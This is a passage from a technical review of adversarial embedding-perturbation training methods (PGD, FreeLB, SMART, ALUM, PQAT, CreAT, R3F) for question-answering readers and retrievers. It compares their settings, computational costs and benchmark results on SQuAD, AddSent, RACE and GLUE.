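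The radius can apply to the whole text or to each word piece. A radius of 0.2 for the whole text, spread evenly over 25 pieces, moves each by 0.04. Over 400 pieces, it moves each by only 0.01. The same radius is therefore weaker for a long passage than for a short one, unless the search concentrates the change on a few words. Token-aware virtual adversarial training (*TAVAT*, 2020) normalises the perturbation of each piece separately, then scales each by its size relative to the largest in the text, so pieces with larger gradients may move further. It then limits the perturbation of the whole text.

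The 2021 virtual embedding method by Yang and colleagues moves each word's perturbation by a fixed fraction of the length of that word's embedding in each step, whatever the size of the gradient, so "the" moves proportionally as far as "igneous". Yang and colleagues also object that standard training treats each occurrence of a word separately. Their method therefore keeps two extra tables, one for passages and one for questions, each with a row for every word piece in the vocabulary. Every "rock" in the passage receives the shift stored in the passage table's row for "rock", and the question table works the same way. The backward pass adds up the gradients from all the occurrences that share a row before the row is updated. The tables can be discarded after training, so the finished model is no larger or slower.

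#### Keeping the embeddings from growing

Larger embeddings can make a perturbation of fixed size negligible. In the worked example, multiplying the embedding by 10 and dividing the weights by 10 changes the input to (10, 5) and the weights to (0.2, −0.1). The score is still 1.5, and the model answers every unperturbed input as before, but a perturbation of length 0.3 now lowers the score by 0.067 instead of 0.671.

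The normalisation that Miyato and colleagues used to prevent this replaces each embedding v with

$$\bar{v} = \frac{v - \mathrm{E}(v)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(v)}}$$

where the mean and variance run over the vocabulary and give common words more weight. *Adversarial Learning for Supervised and Semi-supervised Relation Extraction in Biomedical Literature* (2020) uses a simpler fix, dividing all the pretrained embeddings by the largest length among them. Yang and colleagues scale the perturbation instead. They multiply each step by the length of the embeddings, so if the embeddings double in length, the steps double too.

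Zhu and colleagues did neither. They were fine-tuning, or briefly training a model already trained on a large body of text. Fine-tuning uses small learning rates, which probably leave the embeddings little chance to grow. The embeddings would have far more opportunity to grow in a model trained from scratch.

Normalisation also explains why one radius can look much larger than another. Miyato and colleagues found that a radius of 5.0 worked very well on film reviews. Their normalised embeddings had 256 entries of typical size 1, and an average review had 239 words, so its embedding matrix had a norm of about √(256 × 239) = 247. A radius of 5.0 is 2% of that norm. Yang and colleagues used 1% for their standard adversarial training on SQuAD.

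#### Which embeddings to perturb

BERT represents each word piece as the sum of three vectors: one for the piece itself, one for its position in the text and one for its segment, such as the question or the passage. Zhu and colleagues perturb only the word piece's vector, as do Yang and colleagues. Shifting any of the three by δ changes the sum by δ, so the choice of vector makes no difference there. It does matter when the radius is a fraction of the embeddings' length, since it determines which vectors count towards that length.

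For multiple-choice questions, the model reads each option together with the question as a separate input and compares the scores. Zhu and colleagues join the embeddings of all these inputs and perturb them together, so one radius limits the total perturbation and the search can put most of it on whichever option affects the loss most.

#### Step size and number of steps

The table gives settings from work on text. "Relative" means that the figure is a fraction of the length of the embeddings.

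| Work | Norm | Radius ε | Step size α | Steps K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miyato and colleagues | L2 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 1 |
| Zhu and colleagues, GLUE | L2 | 0.15 to 0.6 | 0.025 to 0.15 | 2 or 3 |
| Yang and colleagues, SQuAD, standard method | L2, relative | No separate limit | 0.01 | 2 |
| Jiang and colleagues | L∞ | 0.00001 | 0.001 | 1 |
| Liu and colleagues | L∞ | 0.00001 | 0.001 | 1 |

Yang and colleagues define PGD with a projection, but the algorithm they print doesn't include one, so their "strength" is a step size and the perturbation accumulates across steps. They searched values from 0.001 to 0.1 and chose 0.01 for SQuAD and 0.002 for RACE, a set of multiple-choice reading questions. They used two PGD steps to balance speed and performance.

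The radius ε has little influence if K steps of length α cannot reach it. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the steps fall short in some of their settings and add that the random start can make up the difference, but it often seems too small to do so. On CoLA, a GLUE task about whether sentences are grammatical, ε was 0.2, α was 0.025 and K was 3. The start is typically 0.115 long, so even three steps in the same direction would bring δ only to 0.19. The same holds for two of the other seven tasks. On these three tasks, ε mainly sets the size of the random start.

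In SMART, by contrast, the step is a hundred times the radius, so clipping largely determines the perturbation. SMART divides the gradient by its largest entry, and any entry that is at least about 2% as large ends up at one limit or the other. The result is close to an FGSM step from a random start. Liu and colleagues' algorithm, as printed, omits the division, so the step length depends on the gradient's size.

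Dropout further complicates the search by switching off a random part of the network on every training pass, so that each step attacks a slightly different model. Zhu and colleagues avoid this by keeping the same parts switched off throughout the search. This raised median accuracy from 87.1% to 88.1% on RTE, a small GLUE task in which the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, and raised the score on CoLA from 69.3 to 71.1. Results varied by about a point between random seeds, so the RTE gain alone would be weak evidence, but the change helped on all three tasks they tried.

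### Training loops and their cost

Plain PGD uses K forward and backward passes to find δ and one more to update the weights. Ordinary training uses only one pass per update, so PGD training takes about K + 1 times as much computation. From the K search passes, plain PGD keeps only the gradient with respect to δ and discards the information about the weights. Most of the alternatives try to use that information.

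#### Adding the ordinary loss

Plain PGD trains only on perturbed inputs. Miyato and colleagues add the loss on the original input, as Altinisik and colleagues do in their version of PGD training:

$$L_\theta(X, y) + L_\theta(X + \delta, y)$$

The extra term ensures that the model always learns from some unaltered text, but it brings the count to K + 2 passes if the search starts at random. Miyato and colleagues start at zero, so the first pass of the search is also the ordinary pass, and one backward pass can supply the gradients for both the perturbation and the model's weights. With a single step, they need only two passes per batch.

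#### "Free" training

*Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu et al., 2019) removes the separate search for δ. A single backward pass can produce the gradients for both the weights and δ with almost no extra computation, so the method uses that pass to update the weights to lower the loss and δ to raise it, then runs the same batch again. After m replays, it moves to the next batch and keeps δ as the starting point. To keep the total computation steady, training makes 1/m as many passes through the data.

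On CIFAR-10, ordinary training took 780 minutes and free training with eight replays took 785. PGD training with seven steps took 5,418 minutes, nearly seven times as long as ordinary training. Under a 20-step PGD attack, the free model was 46.8% accurate and the PGD-trained model was 45.8% accurate. On clean images, the free model was 86.0% accurate and the PGD-trained model was 87.3% accurate. On ImageNet, Shafahi and colleagues trained a model to 40% accuracy under PGD attack in two days on four graphics processors, while earlier groups had used 53 or 128.

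The number of replays matters. Two replays gave only 33.9% accuracy under attack, while ten reduced clean accuracy to 83.9% without improving robustness. Repeating a batch too often can make a network lose what it learned from earlier batches, and many replays also sharply reduced accuracy in ordinary training without perturbations.

The method is "free" only in comparison with an equally long ordinary run. *Fast is better than free* (2020) points out that it still needed over ten hours for CIFAR-10, which ordinary training can learn in minutes. It is still used for images. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) uses it instead of PGD to train its robust models, and *SORA* (2026), a paper on faster adversarial training, includes it as a baseline with eight replays.

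Carrying δ over to the next batch makes some sense for images. *SORA* links it to the discovery of universal perturbations, which are single patterns that cause errors on many different images. This reasoning doesn't apply well to text, because the fifth row of δ may belong to "rock" in one passage and "the" in the next. Yang and colleagues' tables avoid this problem because each row belongs to a word rather than a position in the text. Their program rescales the tables and carries them over to the next batch.

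Zhu and colleagues objected to free training for a different reason. It changes the weights after every step, so each update to δ uses a gradient computed with the previous weights, and the perturbation is always slightly out of date.

#### FreeLB

Zhu and colleagues' own method, FreeLB, keeps the weights still during the search but saves their gradients along the way. The name is short for "free large-batch". After K steps, the program updates the weights once with the average:

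```
for each batch (text, answer):
    X = embeddings of text
    δ = random start within radius ε
    G = 0
    repeat K times:
        one forward and backward pass on X + δ gives
            g_θ, the gradient with respect to the weights
            g_δ, the gradient with respect to δ
        G = G + g_θ / K
        δ = project(δ + α · g_δ / ‖g_δ‖, ε)
    θ = θ − τ · G
```

This takes K passes, one fewer than plain PGD. It has the same effect as training on a batch K times as large, with each example appearing under K different perturbations. Zhu and colleagues argue that this should generalise better than training on the final perturbation alone, because the model must answer correctly at several distances from the original example.

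The loop records the gradient for the weights before it updates δ, so the model never trains on the last and strongest perturbation. With K = 2, which Zhu and colleagues list as their setting for four of eight GLUE tasks, half the gradient comes from the random start and half from a single step beyond it. Yang and colleagues' algorithm has the same order and also uses K = 2, so both methods are milder than the term "two-step PGD" suggests.

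With the same step size and number of steps, FreeLB scored higher on GLUE than either PGD or free training. On RTE, the median accuracies over five runs were 88.1% for FreeLB, 87.4% for PGD and 86.7% for free training, compared with 85.6% for ordinary fine-tuning. One of the five free-training runs on RTE failed to converge. Differences of a point are within the variation between runs on this task, so FreeLB's coming first across the tasks is stronger evidence for it than any single margin.

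Zhu and colleagues also tested YOPO, an earlier method that saves time by making extra updates to δ using only the first layers of the network. With two such updates in each main step, YOPO scored between 0.7 and 1.1 points lower than FreeLB on three GLUE tasks. They did not search for the best settings for either method.

#### The smoothness penalty

SMART and ALUM change the thing that the search maximises. Instead of looking for a perturbation that makes the model wrong, they look for one that makes its output different from its output on the original text. Miyato and colleagues had used the same idea to learn from film reviews without labels, under the name virtual adversarial training. If p is the model's distribution over answers for X and q is its distribution for X + δ, SMART minimises

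$$L_\theta(X, y) + \lambda \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \big[\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) + \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)\big]$$

KL(p‖q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the sum of p × ln(p/q) over the possible answers. It is zero when the distributions p and q are equal. λ sets the weight of the penalty. Jiang and colleagues tried λ values of 1, 3 and 5.

In the worked example, the perturbation PGD found lowers the probability of the positive answer from 0.818 to 0.696, and the smoothness penalty is 0.081. The penalty would be the same if the correct label were negative, but PGD would then raise the score to make the model's mistake worse, and the update would try to correct that mistake. The smoothness penalty only keeps the output steady, so correcting mistakes is left to the ordinary loss.

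The random start is essential here because a search starting at δ = 0 would never move. The two outputs are identical at that point, so the penalty is at its minimum and its gradient is zero.

Altinisik and colleagues work out the simplest case, fitting y = θx with a single weight and a fixed δ. Ordinary least squares gives θ = Σxy / Σx². Adding the smoothness penalty gives θ = Σxy / Σ(x² + δ²), which is always closer to zero. This makes the model less sensitive to its input, but it fits the data slightly less well.

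SMART also penalises the model, without perturbing the input, when an update moves its outputs too far from those of a running average of its earlier weights. This is meant to stop fine-tuning on a small data set from destroying what the model learned in pretraining. Jiang and colleagues removed each part of SMART in turn to measure its effect on BERT. On MNLI, a large set of sentence pairs, the full method raised accuracy from 84.5% to 85.6%. Without the smoothness penalty, accuracy was 84.8%, so most of the gain came from that penalty. On the much smaller RTE, the full method raised accuracy from 63.5% to 71.2%, but accuracy still reached 70.8% without the smoothness penalty, so the adversarial search added little.

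ALUM leaves out the running average, which Liu and colleagues considered computationally demanding. They train the model normally first, then add the smoothness penalty. They also apply the penalty during pretraining, when the model learns to fill in missing words. They argue convincingly that it suits this stage better than plain PGD, because the "correct" word is only the one the writer of the text happened to use, and several others might fit. PGD would train the model to predict that one word despite the perturbation, whereas the smoothness penalty only trains it to keep its guesses consistent. They set λ to 10 for pretraining and 1 for fine-tuning, and report that pretraining benefited from the larger value.

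Altinisik and colleagues found the reverse on film reviews. Word-replacement attacks on IMDB succeeded 71.4% of the time against a model with the smoothness penalty and 66.2% against one with PGD training. They attributed this to noisy labels, since many reviews are neither wholly positive nor wholly negative, but that explanation is hard to accept because the penalty doesn't use the labels. Still, their result shows that Liu and colleagues' preference for smoothness may not extend beyond the tasks Liu and colleagues studied.

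#### Counting passes and measuring time

The table counts full passes for one batch. For K = 1, Liu and colleagues count ALUM's extra work as two forward passes and one backward pass, because one backward pass can cover the original and perturbed text together.

| Training loop | Passes per batch | What the weights learn from |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | The original text |
| Plain PGD | K + 1 | The final perturbation |
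| Ordinary plus adversarial loss | K + 2 | The original and the final perturbation |
| "Free" training | m, with 1/m as many rounds through the data | Every perturbation in turn |
| FreeLB | K | The random start and every step except the last |
| ALUM | K + 2 | The original, and the change in output under the final perturbation |
| SMART | K + 2, plus a forward pass for the averaged weights | As ALUM, and the change in output since earlier weights |

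Measured times are usually lower than these counts imply. Training the image model with seven steps took about seven times as long as ordinary training, not eight. Altinisik and colleagues' version, with three steps and both losses, should have taken five times as long, but it took 2.0 times as long on IMDB and 1.8 times on a second set of reviews. In their text, they give the figure as 1.5. They attribute the extra time to one additional backward pass per iteration, which would fit a one-step search better than the three-step search they report. Training time also includes work that adversarial training doesn't repeat, such as loading data.

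Liu and colleagues say an ALUM step takes about 1.5 times as long as an ordinary one, but their own experiment suggests a higher ratio. They trained one BERT for a million steps, using ALUM for the last 500,000, and trained an ordinary BERT for 1.6 million steps to match the training time. If the times did match, each ALUM step took as long as 2.2 ordinary ones. The ALUM run took ten days on a machine with 16 graphics processors. Pretraining RoBERTa for a further 100,000 steps took seven days on two such machines.

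## Training the models that give the answer

Every training loop described so far works with any loss that has a gradient. To use one on a question answering model, a designer must choose which loss the search tries to increase and which embeddings it can change. These choices depend on whether the model copies its answer from a passage, picks it from a list or writes it.

### The loss for an extractive reader

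An extractive reader, such as DrQA's, copies its answer from the passage. Readers built on BERT or RoBERTa also work with start and end probabilities, but they take the question and the passage as one input, with a special marker between them. If the correct answer runs from position s to position e, the usual loss is

$$L = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\ln p_{\text{start}}(s) + \ln p_{\text{end}}(e)\big]$$

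A reader that assigns a probability of 0.8 to the right start and 0.5 to the right end has a loss of 0.46. A perturbation can raise the loss at either boundary. In the Super Bowl passage, it could move the predicted start to another player's name, or it could leave the start on "John" and move the end, adding extra words to the answer. Exact match gives both errors a score of zero, while F1 gives partial credit for the second.

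The question and the passage share one input, so a single backward pass gives the gradient for both, and the search concentrates the perturbation where it raises the loss most. A question may have a dozen word pieces and a passage several hundred, but the question affects the scores at every position, so an L2 search may well perturb mostly the question. This is harmless only if the radius is too small to change the question's meaning.

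SQuAD 2.0 adds questions that the passage does not answer. For these questions, a BERT-style reader should choose the special token at the beginning of the input as both the start and end of the answer. A perturbation raises the loss on them by making some stretch of text look like an answer.

### One shift for each word

Yang and colleagues designed their 2021 method, PQAT, specifically for readers. It gives all the occurrences of a word in the passage one shared shift and all those in the question another, using the two tables described earlier. (The P and Q in the name refer to the passage and the question.)

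The entries of both tables start random, and before each batch the program rescales them to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.01. It then takes two normalised steps, each moving a word's row by 2% of the length of the word's embedding (4% for RACE), and updates the weights with the sum of the gradients from both steps. The printed algorithm has no projection, so only the rescaling limits how large the entries can grow. For RACE, the question table also supplies the shifts for the answer options.

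The table gives results for RoBERTa-base, averaged over four runs with different random seeds. The SQuAD scores are exact match, the RACE score is accuracy, and the scores on the two tests with distracting sentences are F1.

| Training | SQuAD 1.1 | SQuAD 2.0 | RACE | AddSent | AddOneSent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.72 | 79.77 | 74.75 | 59.7 | 68.8 |
| Standard adversarial training | 85.64 | 81.23 | 75.94 | 63.2 | 72.6 |
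| PQAT | 85.87 | 81.66 | 76.32 | 64.7 | 73.6 |

Standard adversarial training accounts for 70% to 80% of PQAT's gain in every column, and sharing the shifts between occurrences accounts for the rest. On SQuAD 1.1, the gain from sharing is probably real, because PQAT leads the standard method by 0.23 points and the standard deviation between runs was 0.08 for PQAT and 0.15 for the standard method. On RACE, PQAT's lead of 0.38 points is about the size of the variation between runs. Using both kinds of shift raised the SQuAD 1.1 and RACE scores slightly further but lowered the SQuAD 2.0 score by half a point.

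PQAT also helped on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. Joint F1, a combined score for the answer and the supporting sentences, rose from 69.3 to 70.4. With the larger RoBERTa-large, PQAT gained only about half as much on SQuAD 1.1 (0.56 points of exact match instead of 1.15) and about a third as much on SQuAD 2.0. The gain on RACE was 1.36 points, nearly as large as with the smaller model.

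### Multiple-choice questions

For multiple-choice questions, the loss is −ln p for the correct option. Zhu and colleagues tested FreeLB on these questions but not on SQuAD. For each ARC science question, a retriever selected ten documents from a collection of 14 million. RoBERTa-large, already trained on RACE questions, then read the documents together with the question and one option at a time.

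FreeLB raised test accuracy from 84.13% to 84.81% on the easier part of ARC and from 64.44% to 65.36% on the harder part. The harder part has 1,172 test questions, so the second gain is about 11 questions. Zhu and colleagues reached 67.75% on the harder part by also training on other sets of science questions, beating every model then on the public leaderboard. They don't report a result for the same training data without FreeLB, so it is unclear how much of that gain came from FreeLB.

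The evidence for FreeLB is weaker on CommonsenseQA. A typical question asks where someone can stand on a river to see water falling without getting wet (on a bridge). FreeLB scored 78.81% on the development set, against 77.56% for the ordinary RoBERTa that Zhu and colleagues trained and 78.43% reported by RoBERTa's developers. On the test set, the best FreeLB model scored 72.2% and ordinary RoBERTa 72.1%. The FreeLB model with the best development score got only 71.84% on the test set.

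Jiang and colleagues did not include reading comprehension in their main experiments with SMART. The closest task was QNLI, which is derived from SQuAD and requires a model to judge whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. SMART raised BERT-base's accuracy from 91.1% to 91.7% and RoBERTa-large's from 94.7% to 95.6%. Without the smoothness penalty, which is the adversarial part of the method, BERT-base reached 91.3%, so the penalty accounted for most of the small gain.

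The results turn negative in *Toward Adversarial Training on Contextualized Language Representation* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which compares several methods on BERT-base. One of its tests, DREAM, has multiple-choice questions about dialogues. The paper's own method, CreAT, also searches for perturbations that disturb the model's internal representation of the text.

| Training | DREAM | RACE |
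|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63.0% | 65.3% |
| FreeLB | 64.1% | 62.8% |
| SMART | 64.5% | 63.3% |
| PGD | 63.8% | 63.0% |
| CreAT | 66.0% | 68.0% |

All three established methods lost at least two points on RACE, where Yang and colleagues had gained 1.2 points with standard adversarial training. The two groups used different models, and they may also have used perturbations of very different strength. Wu and colleagues fixed the radius at 0.1 for every task and tried three step sizes. They report that changing only the step size moved FreeLB's accuracy from 36.6% to 39.8% on HellaSwag, a test of picking the most plausible continuation of a short description. Yang and colleagues chose a step size for RACE only a fifth as large as the one for SQuAD. A designer should therefore expect to tune the perturbation strength again for each new dataset, and a method that helped on SQuAD may not help on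 exam questions.

### Adversarial training during pretraining

All of these methods perturb embeddings while the model learns to answer questions. Liu and colleagues instead perturbed them during the second half of pretraining, using ALUM's smoothness penalty, and then fine-tuned the model on SQuAD in the ordinary way. The table reports F1 scores and includes an ordinary BERT that they trained for longer to match ALUM's training time.

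| Pretraining of BERT-base | SQuAD 1.1 | SQuAD 2.0 | AddSent | AddOneSent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.5 | 76.5 | 54.0 | 64.8 |
| Ordinary, 60% more steps | 89.6 | 77.8 | 56.2 | 65.7 |
| ALUM | 90.8 | 80.2 | 60.4 | 69.8 |

The second row is the fair comparison, because longer training alone explains about half of ALUM's apparent gain on SQuAD 1.1 and about a third on SQuAD 2.0 and AddSent. The remaining gain is still substantial, at 2.4 points on SQuAD 2.0 and 4.2 on AddSent, although training included no distracting sentences and fine-tuning used no perturbations.

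For RoBERTa-large on AddSent, Liu and colleagues report an exact match score of 72.3 and an F1 of 66.0. F1 cannot be lower than exact match, so they must have swapped the two columns. With the columns corrected, RoBERTa-large's F1 is 72.3, and ALUM raised it to 75.5. This comparison didn't include a RoBERTa trained for longer, but on two GLUE tasks additional ordinary pretraining changed RoBERTa's accuracy by only 0.1 points, so training time is a less likely explanation for the gain.

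The stage of training may matter as much as the method. On HellaSwag, BERT-base scored 40.3% after the longer ordinary pretraining and 44.0% after ALUM. When Wu and colleagues used PGD during fine-tuning, accuracy fell from 39.4% to 36.0%. When they used it during 100,000 steps of extra pretraining, the model scored 43.1%, slightly above the 42.6% from ordinary pretraining of the same length. FreeLB gained almost nothing at that stage. Wu and colleagues suggest that these searches mostly fool the output layer, which fine-tuning replaces, so much of what that layer learns in pretraining is lost.

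### Resistance to distractors or better reading

Gains of four or five points on AddSent could come from resistance to distracting sentences, which lie outside the region that the search covers, or from better reading comprehension in general. A method that needs no search achieved similar gains, and it helps separate the two explanations.

Xu, Zou and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Lexical Embeddings for Robust Question Answering*, presented a method called ESC. It picks words at random and replaces each one's embedding with the average embedding of its nearest neighbours. About four neighbours worked best. BERT then processes both the original and the altered text. In a few randomly chosen layers, training penalises the squared distance between the two outputs of self-attention, the operation through which each word takes in information from the others. The model learns to find the answer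 only from the original text. Like SMART, ESC trains the model to stay steady when its input changes, but it applies the penalty inside the model and doesn't search for the worst change.

ESC raised BERT-base's AddSent score from 52.9 to 57.0, even though it should make distractors more effective. To reject the distractor, a model must distinguish "Champ Bowl" from "Super Bowl", but ESC trains it to keep its representation steady under similar swaps. Xu and colleagues say the penalty makes the model rely less on the word itself and more on its context. Their measurements fit this explanation loosely. Replacing embeddings without the penalty gained 0.1 points, the penalty alone gained 1.5, and the two together gained 4.1.

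They also altered the passage and the question separately, which the PQAT experiments did not do. Altering only the passage raised the AddSent score to 55.2, and altering only the question raised it to 54.4. On a set of 56 questions that people had reworded to mislead readers, altering only the question raised F1 from 56.6 to 65.5, and altering only the passage raised it to 59.6. The set is so small that the nine-point gain is equivalent to about five questions. On a larger set reworded by a paraphrasing program, the full method gained one point.

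The next table compares the gains on AddSent with the gains on ordinary SQuAD questions. The last two columns show how much of the gap to a perfect F1 of 100 each method closed. ALUM's starting scores are those of the longer-trained BERT.

| Training | Model | AddSent F1 | Ordinary F1 | Distance removed, AddSent | Distance removed, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial | RoBERTa-base | 59.7 to 63.2 | 91.5 to 92.1 | 9% | 7% |
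| PQAT | RoBERTa-base | 59.7 to 64.7 | 91.5 to 92.3 | 12% | 9% |
| ALUM | BERT-base | 56.2 to 60.4 | 89.6 to 90.8 | 10% | 12% |
| ESC | BERT-base | 52.9 to 57.0 | 87.3 to 88.5 | 9% | 9% |
| ESC | BERT-large | 67.8 to 69.8 | 93.3 to 91.8 | 6% | −22% |

The models in the first four rows gained three to six times as many points on AddSent as on ordinary questions, but training removed about the same share of their errors on both. This would be expected if training made the models somewhat better at reading comprehension in general but did not specifically help with distractors. Only ESC on BERT-large improved on AddSent while getting worse on ordinary questions.

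Training on the distractors themselves gives very different results. Wang and Bansal's AddSentDiverse cut BiDAF's distance on AddSent by 60% and slightly lowered its score on ordinary questions. BiDAF is a much weaker model than RoBERTa, but after this training it scored 12 points higher than the PQAT model on AddSent.

Using a larger or newer model also improves scores more than any of the embedding methods. ESC added 4.1 points to BERT-base's score, whereas switching to an ordinary BERT-large added 14.9. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, BERT-base scored 65.7 F1 on AddSent, FreeLB raised this to 67.4, and extra pretraining with CreAT raised it to 69.5. DeBERTa-large, a newer model, scored 86.5 without adversarial training and 87.3 after pretraining with CreAT.

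Comparing AddSent scores between papers is of little use. Liu and colleagues measured ordinary BERT-base at 54.0, Xu and colleagues at 52.9, and Wu and colleagues at 65.7. The model is nominally the same in all three papers, but the scores differ by nearly 13 points, more than twice PQAT's gain.

### Whether random noise would do as well

If adversarial training mainly helps models read better, searching for the worst perturbation may be unnecessary. Aghajanyan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2020) argued in *Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse* that the search is unnecessary. Their method, R3F, keeps SMART's penalty on changes in the output but uses random noise instead of searching for a perturbation. They count a backward pass as two forward passes. By this measure, ordinary training takes the equivalent of 3 forward passes per batch, R3F takes 4, and SMART and FreeLB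 take at least 6.

R3F did about as well as FreeLB and SMART on GLUE with RoBERTa-large. On MNLI, it matched SMART's 91.1%. On CoLA, it scored 71.2, compared with 71.1 for FreeLB and 70.6 for SMART. The comparison with FreeLB slightly favors R3F, because 71.2 was the best of ten runs and 71.1 was the median of five. R3F's median on CoLA was 70.6, still well above the 68.4 that Aghajanyan and colleagues got from careful ordinary fine-tuning.

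"Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse" argues that fine-tuning on one task damages general features the model learned in pretraining, and that penalizing changes in output limits the damage. This explanation doesn't involve attacks. The paper tests the explanation by fine-tuning RoBERTa on film reviews, freezing it, and training a single linear layer on top for each of six other tasks. Ordinary fine-tuning gave the worst results on all six. R3F, or a variant that also limits how sharply the output layer can respond, gave the best, ahead of SMART. If the explanation is right, training needs some perturbation, but its direction hardly matters.

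Miyato and colleagues found the opposite on film reviews, where random perturbations gave only a small part of the improvement. But they trained a much earlier kind of model and used the noise with the ordinary loss instead of penalising changes in output.

In a 2023 paper, Wu and colleagues addressed the objection by comparing noise with PGD directly, again on BERT-base. In one of their tests, AlphaNLI, the model must choose the better of two explanations for a pair of observations.

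| Training | MNLI | DREAM | AlphaNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.3% | 63.0% | 65.2% |
| Random noise | 84.1% | 63.6% | 64.9% |
| PGD | 85.2% | 64.0% | 64.9% |
| CreAT, disturbing only the encoder | 83.5% | 65.0% | 65.7% |
| CreAT | 85.3% | 66.4% | 67.1% |

They write that PGD beat noise on all three tasks, but the two methods' scores on AlphaNLI are equal. On DREAM, the difference is 0.4 points, and their scores on that task varied by 0.6 to 0.9 between runs in the larger comparison. PGD clearly won only on MNLI, which is not a question answering task. For the two tasks closest to question answering, these figures support the objection.

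Wu and colleagues explain why PGD sometimes does no better than random noise. A model like BERT has two parts: an encoder, which turns the text into a vector for every word piece, and a small classifier, which turns those vectors into an answer. Wu and colleagues measured how far each kind of perturbation moved the encoder's output during the first fifth of training. On MNLI and a set of film reviews, PGD moved it a long way. On DREAM and HellaSwag, PGD moved it about as little as random noise did, even though PGD raised the loss more than any other perturbation. They concluded that PGD had found perturbations that fooled the classifier but barely changed the encoder's output, so the encoder learned nothing from them.

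CreAT changes the search accordingly. If h(x) is the encoder's output for the text x, D is the distance between the model's prediction and the correct answer, and S is the cosine similarity between two outputs, the search looks for

$$\delta = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\; D(x+\delta) - \tau\, S\big[h(x),\,h(x+\delta)\big]$$

The number τ sets how much weight the search gives to moving the encoder's output. With τ at 0, CreAT becomes ordinary PGD training. The model then learns from the original and the perturbed text in equal parts.

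CreAT's gains on DREAM, RACE and AlphaNLI are the best evidence that the direction of a perturbation can matter for question answering, since noise of the same size did not produce comparable gains. The theory behind CreAT, that adversarial training works by disturbing the encoder, is less well supported. If it were right, a search that only disturbed the encoder should have helped on MNLI too, but it lowered accuracy to 83.5%, below ordinary training. Wu and colleagues left the reason for later work.

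Their noise condition also differs from R3F. It trains the model to give the correct answer for noisy text, whereas R3F penalises any difference between the outputs for clean and noisy text. The comparison therefore does not test R3F on question answering. Aghajanyan and colleagues tested R3F on summarisation, GLUE and a multilingual version of GLUE's sentence-pair task.

The same doubt applies to PQAT. Each row of its tables has 768 entries for RoBERTa-base. After rescaling to a standard deviation of 0.01, a typical row has a length of √768 × 0.01, or about 0.28. A step is 2% of the length of a word's embedding, so it would be that long only if the embedding had a length of 14, and RoBERTa's embeddings are probably several times shorter. If so, most of the shift in any one pass comes from the random start and earlier batches, and only a small part from the search on the current text. Yang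 and colleagues' standard adversarial training begins with noise almost 50 times weaker, so its gains are harder to explain this way. They did not run either method with the search switched off, which would have shown how much of the gain on SQuAD and AddSent depends on the search.

### Models that write their answers

A generative model writes its answer one word piece at a time. For a reference answer y made up of pieces y₁, y₂ and so on, the loss on a perturbed input is

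$$L = -\sum_t \ln p\big(y_t \mid x+\delta,\; y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}\big)$$

Like a reader's loss, this loss has a gradient with respect to the input embeddings, so PGD training needs no further change. It could perturb the embeddings of a question and the retrieved passages and train the model to still write the correct answer.

Aghajanyan and colleagues came close to this with R3F, a training method that uses noise. They used it to train BART, a model that reads a text and writes another, to summarise. Its score on ROUGE-1, which measures how many words a summary shares with a reference, rose only slightly on news articles, from 44.16 to 44.38, but rose from 24.19 to 30.31 on long Reddit posts. They noted that earlier methods of this kind had mostly been used for sentence classification, and said R3F made text generation practical because it needs little computation. But they tested on ordinary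 inputs, so the scores don't measure resistance to altered ones.

Work on large generative models has mostly aimed instead to stop them from complying with harmful requests, such as requests for bomb-making instructions. Xhonneux and colleagues (2024) applied PGD-style perturbations to the embeddings of such models. *MixAT* (2025) combined these kinds of perturbations with paraphrased harmful prompts.

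Neither result carries over directly to question answering. An attack on a refusal succeeds when the model gives an answer it should have withheld, whereas an attack on a question answering system succeeds when the model gives a wrong answer to a legitimate question. A model that refused every request would be perfectly robust to the first kind of attack but useless for question answering. For these methods, performance on ordinary questions measures how much the defence degrades the model.

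According to Tamber and colleagues, the training by Xhonneux and colleagues often made models more robust to several families of attack but involved trade-offs in ordinary performance, and MixAT often reduced ordinary performance. Readers trained with PGD, by contrast, mostly gained accuracy on ordinary questions. This may be because a reader is trained on the same task with slightly harder inputs, while a model that learns to refuse acquires a second behaviour that can interfere with answering.

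Recent work that tests for correct answers, such as Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh's January 2026 study, trained small extractive readers on altered text. Tamber and colleagues say one reason generative models are harder to study is that there is no limit to the undesirable outputs they can write, and it is difficult to define when an attack has succeeded. They instead studied models that score texts, because an irrelevant passage that outranks a relevant one is plainly a failure.

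The difficulty is much smaller for questions with short reference answers. If a generative model answers "John Elway" from the original passage and "Jeff Dean" after someone adds a sentence, exact match marks the second answer wrong, just as it would for BERT. AddSent can therefore test a generative model with the same passages and scoring, provided its answers are short enough to match the references.

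## Training text retrievers and rerankers

Retrievers and rerankers rank passages instead of answering questions, so they train on a different loss than a reader does, and projected gradient descent must search for perturbations that increase that loss. Almost everything known about how well this works comes from experiments that Tamber and colleagues published in February 2026.

### The contrastive loss

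A dense retriever scores a passage by the cosine of the angle between its vector and the question's vector. A score of 0.8 means little by itself, because what counts is whether the relevant passage scores higher than the rest. The contrastive loss therefore compares one relevant passage, p⁺, with several irrelevant ones, the negatives. With seven negatives for each question q, the number that Tamber and colleagues use, the loss is

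$$L = -\ln\frac{e^{s(q,\,p^+)/\tau}}{e^{s(q,\,p^+)/\tau}+\sum_{i=1}^{7}e^{s(q,\,p_i^-)/\tau}}$$

The fraction is the relevant passage's share of the total, so the loss is close to zero when that passage scores well above the negatives. The temperature τ controls how large the gap must be. Tamber and colleagues set τ to 0.01 for their retriever. At that value, each additional 0.01 of cosine similarity multiplies the relevant passage's odds relative to a negative by e, or about 2.7.

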